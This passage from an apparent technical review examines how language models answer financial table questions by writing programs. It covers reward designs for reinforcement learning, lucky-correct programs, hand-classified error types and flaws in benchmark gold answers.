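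*Fortune* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without gold programs. The model answered questions about tables by writing spreadsheet formulas. A formula received a reward of 1 if its answer was right, 0.2 if it ran but gave a wrong answer, and 0 if it did not run. The 0.2 gives the model some credit for working formulas before it can write correct ones. Small models write formulas so badly that Cao and colleagues first trained theirs on examples from the larger GPT-4o.

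Their model scored 70.10 percent on FinQA with a vote over ten formulas. A mixed vote used five formulas and five answers from written reasoning, all generated by models trained with similar rewards. It scored 84.22 percent in the paper's results table but 80.47 percent in its text. Either figure is at least ten points higher, so written reasoning must often have been right where the formulas were wrong.

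### The Vietnamese competition

VLSP 2025, a competition in Vietnamese language processing, included a task modelled on FinQA. Each system received a page of a Vietnamese financial report and a question, and had to return an answer and a program in a domain-specific language with FinQA's operations. The organisers ranked the teams by program accuracy.

*Enhancing Numerical Reasoning in Vietnamese Financial Question Answering through Program-Centric Policy Optimization* (Chu, Nguyen Ba and colleagues) describes the winning system among 16 teams. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters wrote out reasoning for about 14,700 training examples, most of them from FinQA and still in English. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on these examples. Its program accuracy on the 497 public test questions rose from 15.09 to 73.84 percent. The larger model scored only 30.78 percent, so here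 too the smaller one probably gained a lot from learning the conventions of the task.

Without the English questions, the student reached only 66.23 percent. Chu and colleagues attribute some of the 7.6-point difference to the alternative correct programs that FinQA supplies for about 40 percent of its questions. But the example they print is the same calculation in nested notation, and a similar share of FinQA's programs, about 41 percent, have more than one step and so look different when nested. The model probably learned a second notation from the alternatives rather than new ways to solve a question.

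Next came reinforcement learning with a reward that Chu and colleagues call program-centric:

$$R = R_{valid}\,(0.7 + 0.2\,R_{exec} + 0.1\,R_{bonus})$$

$R_{valid}$ is 1 for a valid program and 0 otherwise. $R_{exec}$ is 1 if the result matches the gold answer and 0 otherwise. $R_{bonus}$ depends on length: 1 if the program has fewer steps than the gold program, 0.5 if it has the same number and 0.1 if it has more. For the Garmin question, whose gold program has three steps, the formula gives these rewards:

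| Program | Reward |
|---|---|
| The gold program | 0.95 |
| A four-step program with the right answer | 0.91 |
| Only the first division | 0.80 |
| Three steps, but with the 2004 option value instead of the 2005 one | 0.75 |
| A program with a missing bracket | 0 |

A right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. But the formula compares the program with the gold program only by length, and an unfinished calculation gets a higher reward than a complete one with a single wrong figure. Chu and colleagues describe the 0.7 as a reward for correct syntax, but they also write that raising it favours correct programs, so their code may check more than the printed formula does.

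The 0.7 also matters less than you might expect from its size. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples five programs for each question here and scores each one relative to the others. If all five are valid, the 0.7 cancels out, and only the answer check and a mild preference for short programs affect their relative scores.

The rewards raised program accuracy on the public test from 73.84 to 77.87 percent and execution accuracy from 78.07 to 82.49 percent, a gain of about 20 questions on each measure. APOLLO's gain was smaller.

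### A rival that did no training

Nguyen, Ha and colleagues entered the same competition with a system that relied on prompting alone, described in *A Graph-Based Agent Approach to Numerical Reasoning Question Answering*. The model first splits the question into three to five smaller ones that only require finding figures in the report, and answers each. It then samples 15 plans, each a sequence of operations on those figures. The system puts equivalent plans into the same form, picks the most frequent one and runs it. Chen and colleagues instead ran 40 Python programs and chose the most common result.

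On the private test, whose answers the organisers kept hidden, the two systems scored:

| System | Execution accuracy (%) | Program accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with rewards, Qwen3-8B | 79.88 | 76.63 |
| 15 sampled plans, Qwen3-8B | 79.14 | 69.82 |
| 15 sampled plans, Qwen3-32B | 84.00 | 74.07 |

With the same 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but the trained model's programs matched the gold program 6.8 percentage points more often. So on this test, training mostly taught the model to write programs the way the annotators did. It may have done more than that, since the trained model's execution accuracy was also four points higher on the public test.

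Some of the mismatches are harmless. In one question, first-quarter profit is 1,041, which is 29.2 percent of the annual plan. The gold program divides 1,041 by 0.292, while the pipeline's program first divides 29.2 by 100 and then divides 1,041 by the result. Both give 3,565.07, but the pipeline's program lost credit for program accuracy.

The 15 plans account for only part of the pipeline's success. With the 8-billion-parameter model, execution accuracy on the public test was 41.05 percent when the model wrote a program in one step from a simple prompt, 72.84 percent for the pipeline with a single plan, and 78.47 percent with 15. Removing the smaller questions but keeping the 15 plans lowered accuracy by only 0.09 points. Much of the gain over 41 percent therefore probably came from the planning prompt, which includes conventions such as subtracting the old value from the new one and never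 multiplying a ratio by 100 to get a percentage.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined a sample of failures. In most of these, all or nearly all of the 15 plans made the same mistake, and in a smaller number the right plan lost the vote.

### Right answers from wrong programs

Filters and rewards that check only the answer can accept a wrong program that reaches the right number. For example, the gold derivation for a TAT-QA question about the average rate of inflation in 2019 is (2.9 + 2.9) / 2. A program that copies a single 2.9 from the table would pass.

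An invented example shows why this matters for training. Suppose a report gives revenue of 400 one year and 440 the next, with costs of 200 and then 220, and the question is how fast revenue grew. Revenue, costs and profit all grew by 10 percent, so a program that uses any of the three passes the check. In another company's report, revenue goes from 500 to 550 and costs from 300 to 360:

| What the program calculates | First report | Second report |
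|---|---|---|
| Growth in revenue | 10% | 10% |
| Growth in costs | 10% | 20% |
| Growth in profit | 10% | −5% |

A model trained on the second or third program learns to read the wrong row, even though both programs passed the answer check.

Such coincidences are easy to find in real reports. *UniRPG* (Zhou, Bao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from TAT-QA in which the question asks for the change in basic earnings per share, which is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06. The next row of the table has diluted earnings per share, which also counts shares the company may have to issue later, and its change is also 0.52 − 0.46 = 0.06. When Zhou and colleagues searched without the derivation for programs that reach the gold answer, they found about eight per question on average.

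A model trained on all of these programs reached 66.1 percent exact match on the test questions, against 67.1 percent for a model trained on programs built from the gold derivations. The small gap is reassuring, but exact match checks only the answer, so it would also credit a program that reached the right answer by luck.

*HiTab* (2021) used hand-written correct programs for 150 questions to count the cases in which a model's wrong program had produced the right answer. The questions were about tables from statistical reports and Wikipedia, not company accounts. The rate was 19.0 to 39.3 percent for models trained only on answers, depending on the training algorithm, and 10.3 to 23.9 percent when the training also used annotations of the relevant headers, cells and operations. These were small models that got fewer than half of the questions right, so the rates may well be lower for stronger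 ones.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines 1,000 mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2 percent of the steps were wrong, and a reward based on the answer would reinforce them. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9 percent of the steps were correct, and the same reward would not reinforce them. These steps were written reasoning, though, and an error in prose may not affect the result, while a wrong line of code usually does.

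For financial programs, the VLSP scores give a rough ceiling. On the private test the winning model gave the right answer to 79.88 percent of the questions and a program equivalent to the gold one on 76.63 percent. So on only about 3 percent of the questions did it reach the right answer with a program that did not match, and some of those programs were probably valid alternatives. (The ceiling misses programs that copy the right digits from the wrong row, which would count as matches.)

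The rewards also did not seem to encourage programs that reach the right answer by luck. The gap between the two measures on the public test grew from 4.2 points before reinforcement learning to 4.6 points after it, a difference of about two questions. Rewards based on answers may be fairly safe for a model that has already learned from worked solutions, but a model that learns from answers alone has less to steer it away from such programs.

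### Writing the program first

Another way to avoid lucky programs is to start with a program and write a question to fit it, as Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) do in *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning*. Their method, TaNOS, picks one to four operations at random, fills them with cells from a company's table and runs the result. A template turns the program into a question, and GPT-3.5 rewords it. The answer is correct by construction, since the question describes the program. Cho and colleagues used this method to make NumReason-500, a collection of 100,000 examples from the annual reports of S&P 500 companies.

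They wanted to help models handle unfamiliar tables, because ordinary training on FinQA transfers poorly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each of three sets of questions, all from American company filings, and tested it on all three. The third set, MultiHiertt, covers reports with several nested tables.

| Trained on | FinQA (%) | MultiHiertt (%) | NumReason-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 68.72 | 43.74 | 39.66 |
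| MultiHiertt | 50.51 | 61.96 | 13.60 |
| NumReason-500 | 27.44 | 21.56 | 99.54 |

The figures are program accuracy, and the FinQA column covers only questions about tables. A model trained on FinQA scores 25 points lower on MultiHiertt than on FinQA, partly because MultiHiertt is harder. On MultiHiertt, it scores 18 points lower than a model trained on that dataset.

The drop on NumReason-500 is weaker evidence about reasoning. Cho and colleagues count a program as correct only if it matches the gold program character for character, and NumReason-500 multiplies percentage changes by 100 where FinQA leaves them as ratios. Some of its questions also use invented terms, such as "operation_2", that a model could not have learned from FinQA.

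Cho and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to models associating particular row names with particular operations. To test this, they replaced the names in NumReason-500 with arbitrary words, such as "burger" for "revenue". A model trained on the original names fell from 99.54 to 83.21 percent with the replaced names, while a model trained on arbitrary names scored 99.25 percent on a new set of arbitrary names.

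TaNOS therefore trains first on arbitrary names and then on FinQA. It also gives the model a *sketch* of the calculation, which contains the formula and the rows but not the years. For example, the sketch for a percentage change in operating cash flow is (operating cash flow − operating cash flow) / operating cash flow. With sketches, TaNOS scored 83.46 percent on FinQA and 70.01 percent on MultiHiertt, where it outscored the model trained directly on MultiHiertt.

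But the model needs a sketch for every new question too, and in these tests a script supplied it from the dataset's annotations. Without sketches, TaNOS's execution accuracy on FinQA fell from 85.38 to 41.03 percent, while the model with ordinary training scored 72.18 percent. Cho and colleagues consider the requirement light, because people who ask a numerical question often know what calculation they want. That is plausible for a percentage change, but less so for a question like Garmin's, where working out the formula is most of the difficulty.

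## Wrong programs worked through, and how common each error is

Several papers print some of their failures in full, including the figures from the financial report, the generated program and the gold answer, which is enough to compute both versions and see where they differ. Every wrong program worked through below is a silent error.

### Missing facts

American Water Works is a US water utility. Its 2014 annual report has a table of unrecognized tax benefits, which are tax savings that the company has claimed but might have to give back:

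| Row | Amount |
|---|---|
| Balance at January 1, 2013 | 180,993 |
| Increases in current period tax position | 27,229 |
| Decreases in prior period measurement of tax positions | −30,275 |
| Balance at December 31, 2013 | 177,947 |
| Increases in current period tax positions | 53,818 |
| Decreases in prior period measurement of tax positions | −36,528 |
| Balance at December 31, 2014 | 195,237 |

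A FinQA question asks for the net change in tax positions in 2014. The gold program combines the 2014 increase and decrease and adds 157 for interest and penalties, which comes from the text below the table. FinQANet's program is quite different:

| | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | `add(53818, -36528), add(#0, 157)` | 17,447 |
| FinQANet | `subtract(27229, 53818)` | −26,589 |

FinQANet's retriever found the two "increases" rows and the final balance, but not the decrease or the 157. Chen and colleagues point out that the two "increases" rows are hard to tell apart. Only their position in the table shows which year each belongs to, and FinQANet loses that position when it turns each row into a separate sentence. The generator then had a question about a change and two figures for what looked like the same item, so it probably followed the usual pattern of subtracting one from the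 other. It also subtracted them in the order that makes a rise negative.

The gold answer is doubtful too. The 157 is the balance of interest and penalties at the end of 2014, down from 242 a year earlier. Including the change in that balance would mean subtracting 85 rather than adding 157.

A model that reads the whole page can also leave out a fact. *FinMMR* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) tests models on financial questions whose tables appear as images. One question asks what percentage of a company's leased locations are in Texas. The table lists 19 for Texas and 211 in total, and the text mentions about 81 more outside the United States. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a program that added up the table and divided 19 by 211, which gives 9.005 percent. The gold answer includes the locations outside the United States and is 19 ÷ 292, or 6.507 percent. The table's last row, "Other", makes the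 table look complete.

Tang and colleagues instead blame the error mainly on the program not counting each state separately in two table rows, "Minnesota, New York" (9) and "Illinois, Ohio, Maryland" (8). But counting them separately would bring the total to 317 and the answer to 5.994 percent. Their gold answer counts each row once, as the program did, so the missing 81 locations explain the whole difference.

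### Figures from the wrong year or row

Another FinMMR question is how much a medical company's respiratory sales grew between the third and fifth years in a table. The program used 87.73 for the third year and 150.01 for the fifth, and returned 70.99 percent. The correct fifth-year figure is 120.01, which gives 36.79 percent.

The program took the sixth year's sales, 150.01, instead of the fifth year's, 120.01. The growth rates in the table rule out a misread digit. They are 14, 20 and 25 percent for the three years after the third, and applying them to the third year's 87.73 gives 100.01, 120.01 and 150.01. The question refers to "the fifth year" instead of a calendar year, so the model had to count columns and was off by one.

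FinQANet made a stranger mistake with a report from Kellogg, the cereal company. Underlying operating profit was $2,014 million in 2012 and $2,098 million in 2013. The task was to calculate the 2014 profit if it grew at the same pace as in 2013.

| | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | `divide(2098, 2014), multiply(2098, #0)` | 2,185.5 |
| FinQANet | `divide(2098, 2098), multiply(2098, #0)` | 2,098 |

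The program's structure is right, and the retriever found the row with both figures. But the program divides 2,098 by itself, so the growth factor is 1 and profit stays the same. The figure it needed, 2,014, looks like a year, and the question mentions the year 2014. That may be why the generator didn't use it, though one example can't prove this.

A model can also take a figure from the wrong row. *TAT-LLM* gives the example of a FinQA question about the percentage change in cash flow hedges from 2010 to 2011. The right figures are 153.7 and 139.9, but the model extracted 153.7 and 375.0. If 153.7 is the 2011 figure, the error turns a 9.9 percent rise into a 59.0 percent fall.

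Sometimes the model finds the right figures and then miscopies one. In one example from *TAT-LLM*, the model wrote a three-year average as (957.4 + 957.4 + 769.1) / 3 instead of (950.4 + 957.4 + 769.1) / 3. This gives 894.6 instead of 892.3. The error is only about 0.3 percent, so an analyst would have little reason to question the answer.

### The wrong formula

A FinQA question asks how much, in millions, a company had drawn on its credit lines at the end of 2016. Credit lines are loans that banks have agreed to provide on request.

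| | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | `subtract(746, 554)` | 192 |
| FinQANet | `multiply(554, const_1000000)` | 554,000,000 |

The gold program subtracts the $554 million still available from the total of $746 million. FinQANet had both figures but used only the $554 million, the figure for the end of 2016, so it reported what was left instead of what the company had drawn. Chen and colleagues attribute this to missing financial knowledge. FinQANet's program also has a scale error, probably because the words "in millions" in the question suggested a conversion. Read literally, its answer is 554 million millions, or $554 trillion.

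More capable models make subtler mistakes with formulas. One FinMMR question asks for the after-tax cost of a bond, meaning the yearly cost to the company that issues it after the tax saved on interest. The bond has a face value of $1,000, a 12 percent interest rate and a life of 15 years. After a $15 discount and a $30 fee, the company receives $955. It therefore pays $120 a year in interest and also loses $45 over the bond's life, or $3 a year. The approximation formula divides the yearly cost by the average of the face value and the amount received:

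$$\frac{120 + 3}{(1000 + 955)/2} = 12.58\%$$

With a 40 percent tax rate, the after-tax cost is 60 percent of the pre-tax cost, or 7.55 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's program reduced the interest to $72 but did not reduce the $3, so its answer was 75 ÷ 977.5, or 7.67 percent. The $3 is also deductible, though the deduction for interest is more familiar. An error this small is hard to spot without redoing the calculation.

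Another program printed in FinMMR uses a level where the question needs a change. The company values its inventory by LIFO (last in, first out), which assumes that it sells its newest goods first. It also reports a LIFO reserve, which is how much more the inventory would be worth if the company assumed that it sold its oldest goods first. The program was meant to find how much net income would rise if the company switched to the oldest-first method. It subtracted 30 percent tax from the whole 2014 reserve of $82,000 and returned $57,400. But most of that reserve built up in earlier years, and only the $18,000 increase since 2013 affects 2014 income, so the right answer after tax is $12,600.

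### Denominators and signs

Programs that calculate growth rates sometimes omit the division by the starting value. *TAT-LLM* includes a question about the percentage change in the stock performance of "hum" (the ticker of the insurer Humana) from 2010 to 2011. The gold expression is (201 − 125) / 125, or 60.8 percent, but the model wrote 201 − 125, which is 76. Companies usually report stock performance as the value of $100 invested several years earlier, so the difference of 76 looks like a percentage, but it would equal the percentage change only if the 2010 value had been 100.

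The reverse also happens. One FinMMR question asks how much the share of contract assets (work done but not yet billed) in a company's receivables increased between December 2019 and June 2020. The share rose from 28.69 to 31.16 percent, and the gold answer is the difference, 2.47. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's program divided the difference by the starting share, which gives the relative rise instead of the rise in percentage points. The model also misread total receivables as 5,058 instead of 5,658.

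| Total receivables | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5,058 | relative rise | 21.50 (the program's answer) |
| 5,658 | relative rise | 8.61 |
| 5,058 | difference in points | 6.17 |
| 5,658 | difference in points | 2.47 (gold) |

Tang and colleagues present this as an error of visual perception, but the misread digit explains only part of it. Correcting the digit alone gives 8.61, which is still wrong. The question is also badly worded. It asks for "the increase in the percentage of the total contract assets proportion", which many people would have taken to mean the relative rise.

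Sign conventions cause similar problems. Khatuya and colleagues show a FINDER program that returned the signed difference between two values when the gold answer was the absolute difference. Whether this is wrong depends on what the person asking meant by "variation", and running the program can't determine that.

### Constants and scale

Another FinQA question is about a company with a $1.4 billion senior credit facility (a large loan agreement), of which $945.5 million is revolving. The task is to calculate what percentage of the facility is revolving.

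| | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | `multiply(1.4, const_1000), divide(945.5, #0)` | 0.675 |
| FinQANet | `divide(945.5, const_1000)` | 0.946 |

FinQANet included the constant but left out the 1.4. Its training data has many programs that divide a figure by `const_1000`, and the model seems to have merged the conversion and the division into one step. The resulting 94.6 percent is a plausible share, so the error is easy to miss. Leaving out the constant instead would have given 945.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 675, which is clearly wrong because a part can't be 675 times the whole.

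A scale error can also occur when the calculation is right. One FinMMR question asks for a company's market capitalization, the total value of its shares, "to three decimal places". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's program multiplied the price of $108.11 by 427,195,037 shares and divided the result by a billion, which gives 46.184. The gold answer is 46,184,055,450.078. The model's choice is understandable, since three decimal places suit a figure in billions much better than one in dollars. A person would probably prefer the model's answer if it were labeled as billions.

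### What an interpreter could have noticed

Python and the DSL treat all these figures as bare numbers. They contain no record that 945.5 is an amount in millions, that 5,658 is the sum of the rows above it, or that a company can't draw more than its credit line. Some of the errors would have shown up if the software had checked such facts:

| Wrong program | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|
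| Tax positions: −26,589 | The opening balance plus the change should be close to the closing balance |
| Contract assets: 21.50 | The rows above the total add up to 5,658, not 5,058 |
| Credit lines: 554,000,000 | The amount drawn cannot exceed the total of 746 |
| Credit facility: 0.946 | Dollars divided by a plain number are still dollars, not a share |
| Operating profit: 2,098 | Dividing a number by itself is almost always a mistake |
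| Average cash flow: 894.6 | Two years rarely have exactly the same figure |
| Texas locations: 9.005 percent | None within the program |
| After-tax bond cost: 7.67 percent | None within the program |

Most of these checks depend on knowing what the figures mean, so someone has to write them for each kind of quantity, as Ko and colleagues did for the formulas in VerifiQuant. The check on contract assets would catch the misread digit but not the choice of formula. The last two programs are internally consistent, so finding their errors requires reading the text or knowing tax rules.

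The interpreter catches code that will not run, but such code accounts for a small share of most models' failures. *SEER* (2023), a paper on choosing the worked examples in a prompt, sorts 100 Codex failures from each of FinQA and TAT-QA. Only 4 of the FinQA failures were execution errors, and none of the TAT-QA failures were.

QVQ-72B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model from Alibaba that also reads images, produced code that ran for only 10.9 percent of FinMMR's hard questions. It answered 6.2 percent of the hard questions correctly, so about 43 percent of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer without raising an error. Tang and colleagues suspect that training the model on long written reasoning damaged its ability to write code.

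### The counts

Several groups have sorted samples of failures by hand:

| Model | Dataset | Failures | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQANet | FinQA | 50 | Retrieval 15%; the rest split evenly between financial knowledge and numerical reasoning |
| Codex, Program of Thoughts | TAT-QA | 198 | Figures 47%; formula 33%; both 15%; actually correct 5% |
| Codex, *SEER* | FinQA | 100 | Figures 76%; operations 45%; gold answer 10%; code did not run 4% |
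| Codex, *SEER* | TAT-QA | 100 | Figures 63%; operations 30%; answer format 10% |
| TAT-LLM, 7 billion parameters | FinQA | 100 | Wrong figures extracted 48%; figures missed 15%; extra figures 8%; operations 19%; figures miscopied 10% |
| GPT-4, FINDER | FinQA | 100 | Retrieval 9%; gold answer or question 7%; logic 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | FinanceReasoning | 80 | Calculation 40%; formula 26%; misunderstood question 25%; figures 9% |
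| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | FinMMR | 100 | Knowledge 38%; computation 32%; reading the image 30% |

The first row can be checked against the test in which FinQANet received the correct facts, which removed about 23 percent of its errors. The hand count attributes 15 percent to the retriever. In a sample of 50 that is a difference of about four questions, so the two estimates are compatible. (The hand count can't be exact, since 15 percent of 50 is 7.5.)

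The two counts for Codex on TAT-QA also agree closely on how often the figures are wrong. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen and colleagues found wrong figures in 62 percent of failures, including those that also had a wrong formula, and *SEER* reports 63 percent. The counts differ more on wrong formulas, at 48 percent and 30 percent respectively. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues looked only at numerical questions, while the *SEER* sample also includes problems with the form of the answer.

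*SEER* also attributes about a quarter of the FinQA errors in figures to worked examples that resembled the question only superficially, and about 17 percent of the errors in operations to a single missing step, such as adding a constant. It reports that on TAT-QA, Codex often miscounted items even when the prompt had four or more relevant examples of counting.

Dong and colleagues sorted their errors by which part of the output was wrong, which requires no judgement about the cause. They compared their student model before and after training, using the same 831 TAT-QA questions:

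| Type of error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer wrong | 224 | 54 |
| Only the scale wrong | 122 | 22 |
| Both wrong, or no answer | 99 | 32 |
| Total | 445 | 108 |

Training removed about three quarters of the errors overall and 82 percent of those in scale alone. Errors in the answer alone made up half of the total both before and after training. This is one of the few comparisons that uses the same categories, model and questions both times, so the counts can be compared directly. But the categories don't separate a wrong row from a wrong formula, because both count as errors in the answer.

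### Why are there still calculation errors?

The most puzzling entry in the table of hand counts is for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Calculation errors made up 40 percent of its failures, yet *FinanceReasoning* (Tang et al., 2025) states that these failures came from programs, where a computer does the arithmetic.

FinanceReasoning has 2,238 questions, which come with all the facts needed to answer them. Tang and colleagues graded their difficulty by the length and number of operations of the gold program, and sampled failures at each level:

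| Difficulty | Misunderstood question | Wrong formula | Wrong figure | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| Medium | 5 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Hard | 8 | 14 | 3 | 15 | 40 |

The 40 sampled failures probably contain written reasoning instead of programs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.3 percent on the 238 hard questions when it wrote programs, so it failed on only 35, too few for the sample. With written reasoning it scored 83.2 percent, which is exactly 40 failures. The four failures that Tang and colleagues print as examples also contain written reasoning and no code from the model.

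In one example, the model had to find the price of a two-year bond that pays no interest. It discounted at 8.4 percent instead of 8, which Tang and colleagues classify as a misunderstanding. It also made an arithmetic error that Python would not make. The last step was 922.8234 ÷ 1.084, which is 851.313, but the model wrote 851.299.

The example of a calculation error comes from pricing a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. The standard pricing formula, Black–Scholes, uses a logarithm and two values from the normal distribution. DeepSeek-R1 gave a price of $5.44, but the gold answer is $5.46. The error is almost 0.4 percent, and FinanceReasoning allows at most 0.2 percent.

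Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to excessive rounding. The visible mistake is the logarithm of 150/140, which the model gave as 0.06908 instead of 0.06899, but it doesn't explain the gap. Putting the model's intermediate values into the formula and calculating precisely still gives $5.46, because the two terms of the formula shift by almost the same amount. The error must come from a later step, most likely the values of the normal distribution, which the model also had to estimate by hand.

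In one question, a borrower takes out a $250,000 mortgage for 30 years at 3.75 percent, and the task is to find how much principal he repays in the first year. DeepSeek-R1 used the right formula for the remaining balance, which includes 1.003125 raised to the 360th power, but got $245,366.50 instead of $245,403.05, an error of 0.015 percent. The answer is the much smaller difference between that balance and $250,000, so the same error made it 0.8 percent too high, at $4,634 instead of $4,597. The model tried to check its work with a month-by-month schedule but kept the wrong answer. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the same reasoning into Python, the program returned $4,597.

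DeepSeek-R1 probably made at least some of its calculation errors because it did the arithmetic itself. Tang and colleagues found that having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the code corrected 91.7 percent of the calculation errors.

This doesn't explain the 32 computation errors in FinMMR, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did write programs. Tang and colleagues print only one example, the market capitalization in billions, where the multiplication was exact and only the scale differed from the gold answer. Their category includes "precision control", and the discussion of calculation errors in FinanceReasoning mentions unit conversions, percentage formats, significant digits and signs. Running a program in an interpreter doesn't prevent any of these errors, and they can occur on the easiest questions. That may be why calculation errors are as common among failures on easy questions as among failures on hard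 ones.

There is a third possibility. A reasoning model may work out a number in its reasoning and then paste it into the code. For the mortgage, such a program would be:

```python
remaining_balance = 245366.50
ans = 250000 - remaining_balance
```

The interpreter does the subtraction correctly but returns the wrong answer. In FinMMR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 both reasoned at length in text before writing any code, so they had plenty of opportunity to paste a result from that text into the program. But none of the FinMMR programs that Tang and colleagues print contains a pasted result, and they don't count how often this happened.

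### One program, five labels

The hand counts look comparable, but the categories don't mean the same thing from one paper to the next. The Kellogg program, which used 2,098 twice instead of 2,098 and 2,014, would probably get a different label in each:

| Labelling scheme | Label for the Kellogg program |
|---|---|
| *FinQA* | Numerical reasoning (the label Chen and colleagues chose) |
| *Program of Thoughts Prompting* | Value grounding error |
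| *TAT-LLM* | Wrong evidence or wrong values, depending on the step that lost the 2,014 |
| FINDER | Logical error, because the retriever found the right row |
| *FinanceReasoning* | Numerical extraction error |

That difference in labels is why FINDER's 84 percent for logic and Codex's 33 percent can't be compared.

The share of each error also depends on how strictly answers are marked. *FinChain* (2025) sorts written answers to 200 financial questions, and its expert reviewers moved some borderline calculation errors into the "no error" category because the difference was immaterial. They might well have done the same with the $5.44 option price. A looser tolerance would reduce the share of calculation errors and raise every other share, even with the same model.

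Formula errors rose from 5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's easy failures (1 of 20) to 35 percent of its hard ones (14 of 40), a difference unlikely to be chance. But DeepSeek-R1 also failed more often on hard questions, so these shares don't show how common each error was across all questions. Assuming that the sample is from written reasoning, formula errors affected about 0.5 percent of all easy questions and 5.9 percent of hard ones, while calculation errors rose from 4.6 to 6.3 percent. Harder questions mostly added formula errors, but calculation errors also became slightly more common, even though their share of failures fell.

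Error counts for Codex or FinQANet may not predict which errors a model from 2026 makes, because the models differ greatly in strength. In *FinChain*, GPT-5-mini got most of the questions right, and its failures were mainly in calculation and financial concepts. Finance-Qwen, a weaker model, got most of them wrong and failed in many different ways.

When the model has to pick figures out of a page itself, as Codex and TAT-LLM did, wrong figures are the most common problem and appear in more than 60 percent of failures. In FinanceReasoning, where the questions supply the facts, they account for only 9 percent. The retriever causes few failures, so the model usually has the right row or sentence when it goes wrong. Mistakes in formulas and financial knowledge are a substantial problem in every sample, including those from the strongest models. Code that won't run was rare for Codex, the only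 model whose hand count has a separate category for it.

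## Errors in the benchmarks and in the marking

In the hand counts that include a category for benchmark and marking errors, 5 to 10 percent of the failures were in that category because the gold answer was wrong, the question was unclear, or a correct answer was marked wrong. The true share may be higher, because a reviewer who starts from the gold answer can easily miss that it is wrong. One of the failures shown in the main text of *FinQA* in fact gives the right answer.

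### A failure with the right answer

The question is about the percentage change in the total fair value of non-vested shares, whose average fair value was $42 in both years.

| | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | `multiply(762, 42), multiply(713, 42), subtract(#1, #0), divide(#2, #0)` | −0.0643 |
| FinQANet | `subtract(713, 762), divide(#0, 762)` | −0.0643 |

The results are identical because the price cancels:

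$$\frac{713 \times 42 - 762 \times 42}{762 \times 42} = \frac{713 - 762}{762}$$

Chen and colleagues present this as a failure at complex four-step reasoning. But FinQANet may well have ignored the price. If the average value in 2010 had been $45, the total would have risen by 0.25 percent, and FinQANet's program would still have given a fall of 6.4 percent. The answer alone therefore can't show whether the program is a sensible shortcut or a lucky mistake.

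Execution accuracy counts FinQANet's program as correct. Program accuracy depends on how the marking assigns symbols to numbers, which *FinQA* does not specify. If each distinct number gets one symbol, 762, 42 and 713 become a, b and c. The gold program is then (cb − ab) / ab, which simplifies to (c − a) / a, the same as FinQANet's, so FinQANet's program passes. If the two 42s get different symbols, b and d, the gold program is (cd − ab) / ab, and FinQANet's program fails. The first scheme seems more natural, because the marking has to match equal numbers across the two programs anyway.

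### Where each measure goes wrong

Replacing numbers with symbols removes everything the report reveals about how they are related. In the American Water Works table, the change in unrecognized tax benefits during 2014 can come from the year's movements or from its two balances:

`add(53818, -36528)` gives 17,290

`subtract(195237, 177947)` gives 17,290

Two programs can both correctly calculate the change in a balance, one by adding the movements (a + b) and the other by subtracting the opening balance from the closing balance (c − d). These expressions are not algebraically equivalent, so if one were the gold program, the other would fail on program accuracy. The same happens when one program uses `table-average` on a row and another adds the row's figures and divides by their number.

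"Program accuracy" also refers to more than one test. Cho and colleagues require a character-for-character match, so a program fails even if its only difference is that it adds the same two numbers in the opposite order.

Execution accuracy has the opposite flaw, since a wrong program can return the right answer. A worked example in *run_finqa_direct.py*, a public script for testing Codex's direct answers on FinQA, concerns whether certain equity awards, worth $3.3 million, exceeded the value of the equity granted that year. The company granted 607 thousand shares at $18.13 each, or about $11.0 million, so the answer is no. The program `greater(3.3, 18.13)` also returns no, but it compares the awards' value in millions of dollars with the price of a single share.

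### How well people do

Chen and colleagues hired two more finance professionals to answer a sample of 200 questions and write out the steps, to find out how well a person can do on FinQA. They gave the same task to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

| | Execution accuracy (%) | Program accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First professional | 92.25 | 89.44 |
| Second professional | 90.06 | 85.53 |
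| Professionals, average | 91.16 | 87.49 |
| Crowd workers, average | 50.68 | 48.17 |

On about 3.7 percent of the questions, the professionals reached the gold answer with a program that did not match the gold program. This is a rough estimate of how often valid programs are marked wrong under program accuracy, since experts probably got few answers right by luck.

The professionals' errors also say something about the gold answers. Together they gave 17.7 wrong answers per 100 questions, but their agreement on execution accuracy was 92.65 percent, so they disagreed on only about 7.4 questions per 100. Whenever just one of them matched the gold answer, they disagreed. The other 10.3 errors must therefore come in pairs, which means that both professionals missed the gold answer on at least 5 questions in 100. Independent slips would produce less than one such question. (This assumes that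 both answered the same questions. The scores are not whole numbers of questions out of 200, so some questions may be missing.)

When two qualified people independently disagree with the gold answer, it is reasonable to suspect that the gold answer is wrong, though some of those questions may be ones that would mislead any reader.

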